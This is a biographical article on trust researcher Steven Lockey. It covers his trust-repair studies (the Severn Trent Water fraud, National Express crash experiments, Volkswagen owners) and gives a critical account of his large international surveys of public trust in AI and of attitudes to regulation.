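# Steven Lockey, researcher on trust in organisations and in artificial intelligence

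## Training in England and research on how organisations regain trust

Steven Lockey, who also publishes as Steve Lockey, is a management scholar who studies how companies lose and regain trust and, in his later work, how far the public trusts artificial intelligence. He and Nicole Gillespie, another scholar of trust, have written large international surveys of public attitudes to AI. According to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Steve Lockey*, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Australian government both cited his AI research in 2021 policy documents.

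In this field, trust means a willingness to rely on a person, organisation or system, and so be vulnerable to it, because one expects it to act well. Trustworthiness means the qualities that make someone or something deserve trust. For organisations, researchers usually name ability (it can do the job), benevolence (it cares about the people it affects) and integrity (it keeps to principles they accept), following Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 scheme. Trust repair is what an organisation does to regain trust after a failure or scandal.

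People can believe an organisation is trustworthy and still be unwilling to rely on it. A passenger may think a coach company is competent and decent but not want to board one of its coaches the week after a crash. People also rely on others when they have little evidence, and someone who knew everything about the company would hardly need trust, since nothing would be left to chance. If researchers use a questionnaire to ask only whether a company seems capable and honest, they may find that opinions have recovered and miss that people are still unwilling to rely on it.

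In his doctoral thesis, *The Role of Emotions and Individual Differences in the Trust Repair Process* (2017), Lockey traces his interest in trust repair to a master's degree in management at Durham University Business School. Graham Dietz, a specialist in trust, taught him there and supervised his dissertation on how Parliament tried to regain trust after the scandal over British MPs' expenses. Dietz then encouraged him to propose a doctorate on emotion, which research on trust repair had largely overlooked. Lockey won a scholarship for the doctorate in 2013.

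### The Severn Trent Water case

Lockey's first listed publication, written with Gillespie and Dietz, came before his thesis. *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* traced how a British water company that had lied to its regulator worked to regain trust. In this field, an "integrity violation" is a breach of trust through dishonesty or unfairness rather than incompetence. The paper appeared in *Business Ethics Quarterly* in July 2014, five years before Lockey joined Gillespie in Queensland, so their surveys of AI grew out of an existing partnership.

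Severn Trent Water serves about four million homes and businesses, none of which can switch supplier. The regulator, Ofwat, caps prices and sets targets in areas such as leakage and customer service. It relies on figures the companies supply, because it lacks the means to audit them all, and Severn Trent Water gave it false ones. In 2002 an employee warned his manager, in an email headed "Lies, damn lies and statistics", that meeting the targets on paper would take more selective reporting than he could accept. The manager signed off the figures anyway. In May 2004 another employee alleged through the whistleblowing procedure that his bosses had told him to manipulate data on leakage, bad debts and income. The board publicly denied the allegation and asked the company's own auditors to investigate. It also subjected the whistleblower to a disciplinary hearing, led by one of the managers he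 had accused, and sent Ofwat an edited summary of the auditors' report that omitted key evidence. He went to the press, and that November the *Mail on Sunday* accused the company of a £75m fraud.

A new board took office in February 2005. A year later it learned of a second deception, in the customer relations department, where staff had an internal document with instructions on how to distort performance data and which manuals to swap in if inspectors called. This time the company agreed the terms of an investigation with Ofwat at the outset and handed over the document as soon as it surfaced. It had also begun to apologise in public, and volunteered £10.6m in refunds to customers. Ofwat still fined the company £35.8m, or 3% of its turnover, in April 2008 over the customer relations data. In July the company pleaded guilty at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, to two charges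 of misrepresenting data, and paid a £2m fine and £220,000 in costs. The judge had halved the fine from £4m because of the early plea and the company's cooperation.

Gillespie and colleagues analysed these events using two existing four-stage models. Pfarrer and three co-authors proposed in 2008 that a disgraced company recovers its standing by discovering what happened, explaining it, doing penance and rehabilitating itself. They advised companies to move through the stages as fast as possible and, at each stage, to attend to whichever group then has the most power over them. In 2009, Gillespie and Dietz published a model consisting of an immediate response, a diagnosis of the causes, reforms across the whole organisation, and an evaluation of the reforms. They wrote it with employees in mind and warned against haste, since a rushed diagnosis can do as much harm as a slow one.

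The evidence consisted of six interviews, 14 internal company documents and 241 media reports from 2004 to 2011, together with annual reports and the regulator's publications. Lockey is the third listed author. Two of the three authors worked through the interviews and documents separately, but the paper does not identify which two or otherwise describe how the work was divided.

The analysis produced seven themes, four of which support the existing models. Denial and concealment block recovery, while openness about the wrongdoing and its causes helps it, as does accepting punishment and making amends. The importance of each stakeholder group also shifts as the affair unfolds. The first board treated the whistleblower as an irritant, but within months he was shaping national press coverage of the scandal. The other three themes are new propositions. Recovery is faster and more likely if staff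 can keep or rebuild a positive idea of what their organisation stands for, and if the senior managers from the scandal years have left. After dishonesty, as opposed to incompetence, new rules and procedures will not be enough unless the culture also changes.

The contrast between the two boards is the most persuasive part of the paper, because one company tried both concealment and candour within a few years. But Severn Trent Water adopted candour at the same time as it changed its leadership, so nobody can tell from this one case how much each contributed, or whether the old board could have regained trust by changing its approach. The authors left that question to later research.

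The outcome is also hard to judge, because no one had surveyed trust in the company before, during and after the scandal. The authors used indirect signs instead. The company ranked in the industry's top quarter on three of nine comparable performance measures in 2005–08 and on eight in 2008–10. That improvement is evidence of trustworthiness more than of trust. Ofwat's decision to let the company investigate itself in 2006 is better evidence of trust, because Ofwat had something to lose and chose to rely on the company. Customers had no choice, as the company was a monopoly. Five of the six interviewees were senior managers looking back on a recovery that most of them had helped to run, and the sixth was a trade union official. The authors checked the interviews against documents and press reports, and added in a postscript that inspectors found fabricated results in 2010 at a laboratory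 in another part of the Severn Trent group.

### The doctoral thesis

Dietz died in December 2014, shortly after approving the ethics form for the first of Lockey's doctoral studies. Robert Lord and Rosalie Hall took over supervision, and Lockey submitted his thesis in April 2017.

Lockey objected to how researchers on organisations usually measure trust. They ask people how able, benevolent and honest another party seems, and call the answer trust. Möllering, who criticised this practice, had named it the "perceived trustworthiness paradigm". Dietz and Den Hartog found in 2006 that eight of the 14 measures of trust they examined covered only such beliefs. Lockey argued that this approach reduces trust to processing available information, when the interesting question is what people do once the information runs out. Following Dietz and Den Hartog, he treated trust as a process in three steps: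 a belief that the other party is trustworthy, a decision to be vulnerable to it, and an action that makes one vulnerable. Measuring the steps separately lets a researcher see whether something other than belief moves people from one to the next.

Lockey thought research on trust repair had paid too little attention to emotion. Of the 42 papers he reviewed, only five gave it a central place, and only three of those reported data. He considered the models he had worked with in 2014 sound as concepts but too rational, and doubted that a company in crisis could recover by passing neatly through four stages.

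The first study was an experiment about National Express, a British coach company. Lockey recruited 100 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and showed them one of the company's promotional videos. A week later, 82 of them returned and watched a television news report of a real National Express crash in which two people had died. Forty then watched the interview that the company's chief executive had given that day, in which he offered condolences and said he had taken the same type of coach off the road for checks. The other 42 watched an unrelated interview of similar length. After each video, Lockey asked participants how trustworthy the company seemed, how willing they were to rely on it (to get them to their destination safely, for instance), and what mood they were in.

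| Average score | Before | After the crash report | After the second video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to rely, chief executive's interview | 3.83 | 3.00 | 3.26 |
| Willingness to rely, unrelated interview | 4.10 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| Perceived trustworthiness, chief executive's interview | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.35 |
| Perceived trustworthiness, unrelated interview | 3.42 | 3.17 | 3.22 |

Perceived trustworthiness rose more among people who saw the interview with the chief executive than among those who did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Willingness to rely on the company also rose more among those who saw it, but that difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). On average, people who saw the interview ended up thinking as well of the company as they had at the start, but they regained less than a third of their lost willingness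 to travel with it. This supports treating the two as separate, since measuring only perceived trustworthiness would have suggested a complete repair.

Mood seemed to account for part of the gap. Among the 40 who saw the interview, those whose negative feelings eased most also recovered the most willingness, and the change in negative mood accounted for about 25% of the variation in that recovery. Adding the change in perceived trustworthiness raised the figure to 42%, and negative mood was still independently associated with the recovery, while positive mood was not. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation among 40 people. Lockey could randomly assign the interview but not the feelings, so some participants may have felt better because they had regained confidence in the company, rather than the other way round. Unexpectedly, those who watched the chief executive finished with more negative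 feelings than those who watched the unrelated video (1.63 against 1.20). Lockey thought the chief executive might have reminded them of the crash.

Because the first sample was so small, the second study repeated the experiment with 253 people and the same videos. Negative mood was again linked to willingness. Lockey also asked about particular emotions, and changes in fear and joy predicted changes in willingness even after he controlled for general mood and perceived trustworthiness.

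Neither experiment involved people with a stake in the matter or measured what participants did. For the third study, Lockey surveyed 135 owners of Volkswagen vehicles. The company had rigged diesel cars to pass emissions tests, and its exposure in 2015 left many customers with a real grievance. The scandal was also a case of dishonesty, whereas the coach crash had represented a failure of ability. The survey included videos of attempts at trust repair. According to Lockey's summary, willingness to trust mediated the relationship between perceived trustworthiness and distrusting acts. Owners with a lower opinion of the company tended to be less willing to rely on it, and those less willing to rely on it were more likely to act against it. Negative emotions were strongly related to those acts, and emotion seemed to matter more as people moved from belief towards behaviour. Differences in temperament,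 such as sensitivity to others' emotions, had little consistent effect across the three studies.

Of the three studies in the thesis, the Volkswagen study comes closest to real customers but has the weakest evidence about cause. The owners reported their emotions, willingness and behaviour at one point in time, so the links between them cannot show whether anger led owners to act against the company or acting against it made them angrier. The design also fits awkwardly with Lockey's argument that distrust is separate from trust and not merely its absence, because he used distrusting acts to represent the last step of the trust process. He argued that after a scandal such acts better indicate whether a relationship has changed. That seems reasonable, but it means he tested the path from belief to distrust and not the path from belief to an act of trust.

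Lockey received his doctorate in June 2017, and the business school gave him its Outstanding Thesis Award jointly with another candidate.

### Policing research and the Northumbria lectureship

He was also a research associate at Durham University Business School, where he studied the police, and a lecturer at Northumbria University in Newcastle. The University of Queensland does not give dates for either post or say which came first. His policing research covered officers' wellbeing and how leadership, organisational policies and "feeling trusted" affect the attitudes of officers and staff and the service they give. The work on feeling trusted looked at people whom others rely on, rather than people deciding whether to rely on an organisation, as in his thesis.

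Lockey was first author of two journal articles that came out of this work, both written with Les Graham and several others. The first, published in 2019, evaluated how a local community engagement scheme affected residents' fear of crime and their view of the police. The second, published in 2021, examined how stress at work affects exhaustion and engagement among police. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, cited his policing work in its Front-Line Review of Policing, which gathered ideas for change from serving officers and staff. The National Police Chiefs' Council drew on his report about performance-related pay in a submission to the body that advises on police salaries in England and Wales. In August 2019 he moved to the University of Queensland's business school.

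## Surveys and studies of trust in AI at the University of Queensland

At Queensland, Lockey was a postdoctoral research fellow in the group on trust, ethics and governance led by Gillespie, who also held a KPMG-supported chair in organisational trust. He continued his earlier research, and the university's list of his publications for 2021 and 2022 includes a co-written chapter on trust repair, two joint papers on scandals at non-profit organisations and a magazine article of his own on how security services can recover from failure. But from the pandemic onwards he worked increasingly on technology, and he was first author of a 2021 study of who had and had not adopted a contact-tracing app in Australia.

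Lockey has worked repeatedly on AI with Caitlin Curtis and Javad Pool. Curtis, who was also a research fellow in trust, co-wrote all three of the group's Queensland surveys of public trust in AI and was first author of most of what she and Lockey wrote for policymakers and general readers. Pool, who works on information systems, joined for the third survey. He was also first author of a 2023 conference paper on the benefits and risks to the people involved when a community safety service uses AI; Lockey and Curtis were among his co-authors.

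### The 2021 literature review

Research on trust in AI was scattered across computer science, psychology, medicine, law and several other fields. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Lockey, Gillespie and two other Queensland researchers, Daniel Holm and Ida Someh, drew together 102 articles, conference papers and book chapters. They excluded studies that claimed to measure trust but had measured something else, such as emotion or attraction.

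Lockey and his co-authors organised the literature around five features of AI that make it hard to trust. They examined what each feature puts at risk for three groups: experts who use AI in their work, such as doctors; people affected by its decisions; and society as a whole.

| Trust challenge | Experts who use the system | People its output affects | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and explainability | Cannot explain or oversee its output | Cannot understand a decision or give meaningful consent | Knowledge and power gather in few hands |
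| Accuracy and reliability | Answer for errors and unfairness | Suffer harmful or discriminatory outcomes | Bias and inequality become entrenched |
| Automation | Lose skills, professional identity or work | Lose human contact and become data points | Mass unemployment, cascading failures |
| Human-like design | Rely on it too much | Share too much and are open to manipulation | Effects on human connection and identity |
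| Mass data extraction | Answer for privacy and use of data | Lose privacy and control | Mass surveillance |

Someone's place in this table affects what might persuade them to trust a system. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis to a patient needs to understand how the software reached it. The patient may care more about whether the software works for people like them and where their records go.

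Two obvious remedies, explanations and accuracy, proved unreliable. Explanations usually raise trust, but a plausible explanation can also raise trust in a wrong answer. The paper cites a well-known 1978 experiment at a photocopier, in which people complied with a request when they heard a reason for it, even an empty one. Accuracy generally helps too, but players in a large street game often ignored automated advice that was entirely accurate. Participants in another study followed instructions from a system they considered untrustworthy, the reverse of the gap between belief and reliance in Lockey's coach experiment.

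Results on automation and human-like design were mixed. People in one set of experiments resisted medical care from AI unless a human made the decision with the AI's support, while investors in another study trusted fully automated advisers more than human ones. Human features made people trust self-driving cars more, but a very human-like care robot seemed less trustworthy than one that looked like a machine. There was little empirical evidence on mass data extraction because most of the work was conceptual.

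Of the 58 empirical papers, 47 reported experiments, typically with participants playing the part of a user. Lockey and his colleagues doubted that such results carry over to real life, since people probably behave differently in a driving simulator than in a self-driving car on the road. Researchers had also tended to study one group at a time and seldom considered society as a stakeholder. They had mostly asked what makes people trust AI more, although more trust is not always a good thing. Lockey and his colleagues wanted to know what leads people to trust a system as much as the evidence of its trustworthiness warrants, and recommended field experiments and case studies that follow several groups over time. In 2026 Lockey co-authored a case study on trustworthy use of AI in public services, with Natalie Smith as first author. The surveys addressed another of these gaps by questioning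 the general public.

### Australia, 2020

The first survey preceded the review by a few months. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reports a survey of 2,575 Australian adults, conducted between 24 June and 21 July 2020. The team used a representative panel, matched to official statistics on age, gender and state. They also compared the share who had downloaded the government's contact-tracing app, 43%, with the 44% in another national survey. The sample was therefore probably not much keener than other Australians on new technology, or at least on this app. Lockey is the first listed author, but according to a University of Queensland article about the survey, Gillespie led it.

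The team measured trust, trustworthiness and acceptance separately, though pollsters often treat them as one. For trust, they asked eight questions about how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system and to share information with one, each with seven possible answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". For trustworthiness, they asked whether AI systems produce accurate output and whether their developers follow sound ethical principles. For acceptance, they asked people to choose one of five words to describe their attitude to AI.

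Of the Australians surveyed, 31% were willing to trust AI in general, 30% were neutral and 39% were unwilling. They were slightly more reluctant to share information with a system than to rely on its output. Yet only 7% rejected AI, while 42% accepted it, 28% tolerated it and 23% approved of it or embraced it. Many evidently put up with AI but would rather not depend on it. Although 56% agreed that AI systems produce reliable, accurate output, only 31% were willing to rely on it.

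In a small experiment within the survey, the team randomly assigned respondents to answer some questions about either AI in general or one of four uses: diagnosing disease, evaluating employees, predicting crime and choosing investments. More people agreed that AI in general has ability (56%) than that it has integrity and humanity (33%), but the two figures were almost the same for specific uses, at 44% and 42%. Lockey and colleagues thought that stereotypes affect answers about AI in general, whereas people can picture a particular system and judge it. If so, much of the gap may come from asking about "AI" without naming a use. Support also varied by use, from 49% for healthcare to 34% for evaluating employees.

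Many respondents knew little about AI. Only 51% had heard, read or seen anything about it in the previous year, and 59% of those who used social media did not know that social media relies on AI. Their answers may therefore be first impressions more than settled views.

The best-known result is that 96% of Australians expect AI to be regulated. It comes from a question about who should regulate AI, which allowed several answers. Two-thirds chose the government and 42% chose industry, while 4% said that regulation was not needed. The 96% is everyone outside that last group, including anyone who wanted only industry self-regulation. The result is therefore good evidence that few Australians wanted no rules at all, but weaker evidence of support for any particular kind of law. Although two-thirds wanted government regulation, only 32% had high confidence in the federal government to regulate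 AI in the public interest, and 30% had little or none.

The team examined what was associated with trust using path analysis, which estimates the strength of links that researchers propose between variables. The belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient had the strongest link to trust, with a coefficient of 0.50. Uncertainty about AI's effects on society came next (−0.20), followed by the belief that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates (0.17) and familiarity with AI (0.13). The coefficient between trust and acceptance was 0.44. Belief in current safeguards was linked to acceptance only through trust, while the other three also had direct links.

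The authors called these factors "drivers", which implies causation that their method cannot establish. They chose the direction of the arrows in the model, and everyone answered all the questions in a single survey. People who already trust AI may conclude that the law must be adequate, or a general confidence in institutions may produce both answers. They also defined trust in the model as the extent to which people trust AI systems and perceive them to be trustworthy. This merges the belief that AI is trustworthy with the willingness to rely on it, which Lockey's thesis had carefully separated and the survey had measured separately. The model therefore cannot show whether confidence in the law makes people think better of AI or makes them readier to rely on it whatever they think.

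### Five countries, then seventeen

The second survey, by Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis, covered more than 6,000 people in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The University of Queensland (2021) announced the results that June, saying that 72% of people do not trust AI. That figure combines people who were neutral with those who were unwilling to trust AI. Counted the same way, the 2020 survey's figure would have been 69% instead of 39%. A neutral answer might mean mild doubt, a wish to know which system is in question or no opinion at all, none of which is distrust.

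Gillespie said that trust was low in all five countries. Australians were especially mistrustful, and particularly concerned about jobs. The survey's main contribution was to show that the Australian result was not unique. But all five countries are rich Western democracies, so the survey did not show whether people elsewhere felt the same.

The third survey covered 17,193 people in 17 countries in late 2022. Its report, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 2023 and has the same main title as the Australian report. Lockey is the second of its five authors, after Gillespie and before Curtis, Pool and Ali Akbari of KPMG Australia. The survey found 61% of people ambivalent or unwilling and the rest willing, using the same three groups as before. Trust was higher in Brazil, India, China and South Africa, and among younger people, university graduates and managers.

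The 61% figure covers a different set of countries from the 72% figure, including several where people are more trusting. It would have been lower even if nobody in the original five countries had changed their mind, so the drop does not show that trust recovered.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025) returned to the 17-country data in *Trust in AI*, a book chapter for businesses that use AI, this time with Lockey as first author. They reported that trust and acceptance were lowest in countries with advanced economies. People in all 17 countries were concerned about the risks, although most also expected benefits, and people in every country endorsed the principles of trustworthy AI that the team put to them. The contrast between richer and poorer countries is the third survey's most important addition, because the earlier samples could not have revealed it. The reason for it is less clear. People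 in emerging economies may have more to gain from AI or less experience of its failures, and people in different countries also use rating scales differently.

The third survey also covered work in more detail. The team reported in *Trust in the machine*, an article in the business school's magazine Momentum, that 40% of Australians trust AI at work. Across all the countries, 42% of respondents feared that AI would replace jobs in their industry. Gillespie said that most people preferred some AI involvement in managerial decisions to a human deciding alone, provided that humans had at least an equal say.

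Australians were less comfortable when employers used AI to monitor, evaluate or recruit staff. Lockey suggested that people see it as "a blunt tool" for managing others, unable to pick up on what is left unsaid. He also said that fears of mass job losses went beyond the evidence, since recent research showed AI augmenting employees instead of replacing them. He was speaking in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT and before anyone could have studied how later systems affected employment.

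### The case for regulation

On 29 October 2020, Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey published an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, with a headline saying that Australians have low trust in AI and want better regulation of it. The same year, the three made a submission to the Australian government's review of the Privacy Act 1988. Their survey had found concern about privacy. In it, 45% of respondents were unwilling to share data with an AI system, and 69% thought data privacy problems were likely to affect large numbers of Australians within ten years.

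In 2022 they argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* that the organisations deploying AI are key to addressing a "perfect storm" of AI risks. In April 2023 Curtis and Lockey wrote an article for a regulators' newsletter, and in its title they described regulation as the key to responsible AI. According to Lockey's page on APO, an Australian collection of policy research, they argued that society will get the full benefit of AI only if people can be confident that it is developed, used and governed responsibly.

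In Momentum, Lockey explained how the two positions are compatible. He said that regulation of AI still has gaps, but that people already know what processes, controls and reviews good governance involves inside an organisation, and "there is nothing to prevent an organisation from putting these in place today". He also wanted employers to involve staff from several parts of the business in designing and introducing AI, and to retrain staff whose jobs AI could do.

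Lockey and colleagues concluded from the 2020 survey that a stronger legal framework was "a clear pathway" to greater trust. They found that people accept AI when they trust it, and trust it when they believe the law protects them. Between 43% and 47% of Australians disagreed with each of several statements that existing safeguards were adequate, and 25% to 32% agreed.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from people's beliefs about the law to the law itself. If Parliament passed an excellent statute that hardly anyone heard about, trust would not change. By the same reasoning, a publicity campaign that wrongly convinced people they were well protected should raise trust as much as a real improvement in the law. The survey also provides no evidence of what happened to trust in a country that had tightened its rules.

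The reports and the review are also in some tension over what the goal should be. The 2020 report treated ambivalence about AI as an obstacle that could cost Australia economic and social benefits. In the review, Lockey and Gillespie warned that encouraging people to trust without good reason can be manipulative. A survey of people's willingness to trust AI does not measure how far the systems deserve trust, so it cannot show whether encouraging more trust would be justified. The report also said that organisations should make their AI trustworthy as well as trusted. This is the better argument for regulation, because rules that prevent harm are worth having even if they do not increase trust.

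The survey's questions on assurance mechanisms gave organisations a possible reason to act. Between 71% and 80% of Australians agreed that they would be more willing to use an AI system if it had, for example, an ethics certificate or regular independent reviews. But it is easy to agree with such a statement, and the respondents did not have to choose between a certified product and a cheaper one. Lockey and nine co-authors returned to assurance mechanisms in a 2022 conference paper on AI that screens job applicants. Its title describes the mechanisms as "necessary but not sufficient". Three-quarters of the survey's respondents thought that commercial organisations pursue AI for financial gain, and only 19% had high confidence in them to regulate it.

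The University of Queensland lists two policy documents from 2021 that cite the work, the Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology* report and the government's *Australia's AI Action Plan*. It also lists a presentation at the launch of the National AI Centre. The citations do not show how much weight officials gave the research, or whether it changed a recommendation. In April 2022, the agency that advises police forces in Australia and New Zealand invited Lockey to join a panel on AI in policing, a topic that combined his two subjects.

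## The move to Melbourne and the 47-country study

Gillespie left Queensland to become Chair of Trust at the University of Melbourne, a joint appointment with Melbourne Business School. The university's undated announcement, *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*, describes her field as organisational trust with a focus on AI. Lockey became a research fellow at the business school. Both probably moved between 2023, when the 17-country report came out under Queensland's name, and April 2025, when they published its successor from Melbourne.

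Lockey and Gillespie both kept ties with the University of Queensland. It lists Lockey as an adjunct fellow, and Gillespie is an honorary professor there, according to Melbourne Business School's *Nicole Gillespie*. A journal article from March 2026 gives Lockey's affiliation as Queensland alone and Gillespie's as Melbourne and Oxford. He may have left the Melbourne post by then, or the article may record where he did the work, since the authors first submitted it in April 2024.

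*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported the fourth survey in the series, which KPMG helped to fund. Gillespie and Lockey led every stage from design to reporting. Their co-authors were Tabi Ward, Alexandria Macdade and Gerard Hassed. Curtis and Pool, who had worked on the third survey, were not co-authors. The ethics approval came from Queensland, which suggests that planning began before the move.

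### How the survey worked

Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed an online questionnaire. The team again used representative panels, matched on age, gender and region. Professional translators translated the questions into local languages, and different translators translated them back into English to check that the meaning had not changed. The team excluded responses from people who rushed or failed attention checks.

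The study surveyed between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country, so Estonia counts for as much as India in the "global" percentages. Thirty of the 47 countries have advanced economies, where trust is lower, so weighting the results by population would probably have given a higher figure for trust.

Each respondent first read about one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general. Seven questions, much like those of 2020, then measured how willing people were to trust that kind of AI. For healthcare, 52% were willing, compared with 42% for hiring and promotion, 44% for generative AI and 45% for AI in general. Because the assignment was random, the gap between healthcare and the rest reflects the kind of AI rather than differences between the people who answered. Healthcare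 was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

### What the 54% means

Overall, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Gillespie and colleagues combine the last two groups and describe 54% of people as "wary". That word is loose for people who chose the middle option, but the researchers do explain that it includes ambivalent people. Melbourne Business School's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), omits the explanation and says that more than half of people globally are "unwilling to trust AI". This is false. Only 35% of respondents were unwilling, 11 percentage points fewer than were willing.

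The widely reported figure of 72% acceptance of AI includes people who gave the middle answer, whereas the figure for trust leaves them out. Asked how far they accepted or approved of the use of AI, 33% answered "highly" or "completely", 39% "moderately", and 28% "slightly" or "not at all". Counting "moderately" is defensible, since accepting something moderately is still accepting it, whereas being neither willing nor unwilling to trust is not a degree of willingness. But this difference in counting accounts for much of the apparent contrast between the public's acceptance of AI and its lack of trust in it. If only high acceptance counted, fewer people would accept AI than trust it.

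On average, 58% of respondents saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. Lockey's doctoral experiments had also found that belief in trustworthiness exceeded willingness to rely. More respondents had confidence in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%).

Two-thirds of people said they intentionally used AI at least every few months. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, over half had made mistakes at work because of AI, and almost half admitted to breaking their organisation's policies. People may therefore rely on AI more than their stated willingness suggests, and not always because they are confident in it, since half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use it. For an employer, unexamined reliance may be a more pressing problem than low trust.

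### Regulation and assurance

Seventy percent of respondents agreed that AI regulation is needed, 17% disagreed and the rest were unsure. India was the only country without a majority in favour, at 48%. Among Australians, 77% agreed. This figure is a better guide to what they want than the 96% reported in 2020, because the question was more direct.

International law was the most popular form of regulation, with 76% support. Respondents could endorse several forms, and between 64% and 71% backed each of the others, including regulation by the AI industry. These answers show broad support for rules of any kind, but they are weaker evidence of which rules people would choose if they had to give something up.

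The team measured whether people think existing law is adequate by averaging their answers to four statements, such as one that current law helps to ensure the use of AI is safe. Overall, 43% agreed, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral. Gillespie and colleagues write in their conclusion that the majority view current regulation as inadequate, which repeats the press release's mistake with a different question. More people thought the law adequate than inadequate, though the opposite was true in many advanced economies, including Australia, where 30% agreed and just over half disagreed.

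Eighty-three percent of these people did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, only 5% knew of any, although the country belongs to the European Union, which had adopted a comprehensive AI Act. Their views on whether the law is adequate may therefore reflect little more than a general sense of whether someone is in charge. The authors advise governments to publicise the law as well as improve it.

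The assurance mechanisms were more popular than any form of regulation. On average, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if these mechanisms were in place. A right to keep one's data out of the system was the most popular, at 86%. Monitoring for accuracy, staff training and the ability of a human to override the system each drew 84%. Independent checks by a third party were the least popular, at 74%. As in the 2020 survey, respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

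### Advanced and emerging economies

The sharpest divide in the results is between what the International Monetary Fund classes as advanced and emerging economies.

| Share of respondents who | Advanced | Emerging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| See AI as trustworthy | 52% | 69% |
| Accept AI at least moderately | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
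| Have had some AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Think current law is adequate | 37% | 55% |
| Are concerned about AI's risks | 79% | 78% |

The 17-country survey had found a similar divide, but people in some countries may simply give more positive answers to any question. The last row suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because people in emerging economies were no more likely to agree that they were concerned about risks. They did expect more benefit from AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can fill gaps in these countries, for example where doctors are scarce.

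The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem. Online panels in poorer countries tend to attract educated city-dwellers. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree, and only 32% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates were women. The differences between countries remained when the team controlled for age and education. But the team did not control for whether respondents lived in a city, and statistical controls cannot make up for the absence of villagers who are not online. The safest reading is that educated internet users in emerging economies trust AI more than their counterparts in richer ones.

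The two groups also overlap. Trust ranged from 41% in Poland to 79% in Nigeria among the emerging economies, and from 25% in Finland to 54% in Norway among the advanced ones. Only Finland, France, Germany and Japan had lower average trust scores than Australia, and Australians were the least interested in learning more about AI.

Lockey discussed the Australian results on the radio programme The Wire on 29 April 2025, the day the study came out. The story, produced by O’Bryan (2025) and titled *Australian AI literacy and trust levels among the lowest worldwide*, contrasted Australians' low trust in AI and limited knowledge of it with the finding that half of them use it regularly. It also covered the study's call for more regulation, governance and education.

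### The four pathways to trust

The team used structural equation modelling, a broader form of the path analysis in the 2020 survey, to explain why some people trust AI more than others. They grouped the possible influences into four pathways. The knowledge pathway covers people's training in AI and how well they think they understand and can use it. The motivational pathway covers the benefits they expect, and the uncertainty pathway covers their concern about risks. The institutional pathway combines the belief that current safeguards are sufficient with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health services to use AI in the public interest.

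Each pathway is linked to acceptance both directly and indirectly, through trust. The link between trust and acceptance is 0.43, so a pathway's indirect link is its link to trust multiplied by 0.43. Its total link to acceptance is the sum of the direct and indirect links.

| Pathway | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Indirect link, through trust | Total link to acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
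| Institutional | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Motivational | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Uncertainty | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

Institutional factors are by far the strongest predictor of trust in AI. They also best predict acceptance, but their lead over expected benefits is much smaller. Concern about risks barely predicts either, which fits the finding that people in richer and poorer countries are equally worried about AI but differ in how much they trust it. Once the model includes all four pathways, living in an emerging economy has almost no separate link to acceptance.

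The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a study of attitudes. Part of the reason may be that the questions overlap. The institutional pathway includes a statement that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable with the use of AI. The measure of trust, which again merges willingness to rely with perceived trustworthiness, includes a statement that AI applications are safe and secure to use. Someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other, because the two statements are nearly the same. The 0.62 therefore probably overstates how much a separate belief about institutions contributes.

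As with the 2020 model, answers from a single survey cannot show whether confidence in institutions causes trust, trust causes confidence, or something else causes both. Gillespie and colleagues state that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", but they still use the causal term "drivers". To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow the same people through a change in the law, or tell a random half of a sample about existing protections and see whether their trust rises.

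### Change since 2022

Seventeen of the countries had also been included in the third survey, conducted just before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The team compared answers to questions that had stayed the same, leaving out generative AI because the earlier survey had not covered it. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw it as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%.

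Brazil changed more than most. Half of Brazilians were worried about AI in 2022 and three-quarters in 2024. The share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 67% to 53%. Gillespie and colleagues write that assurance mechanisms became more important to people in all 17 countries, but in their country table Brazil's average fell from 5.9 to 5.6 out of 7.

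These were two separate samples, so nobody knows how many individual Brazilians changed their minds or which ones. This matters because the authors explain the decline by saying that people who used AI more came to see its limitations and relied on it more cautiously. Within the 2024 survey, frequent users trusted AI more than other people did. Growing use and falling trust could still go together if, for instance, the newer users were more sceptical or news coverage alarmed people who did not use AI. Although the reason for the decline is a guess, the decline itself is fairly secure, since willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries and worry rose in 15.

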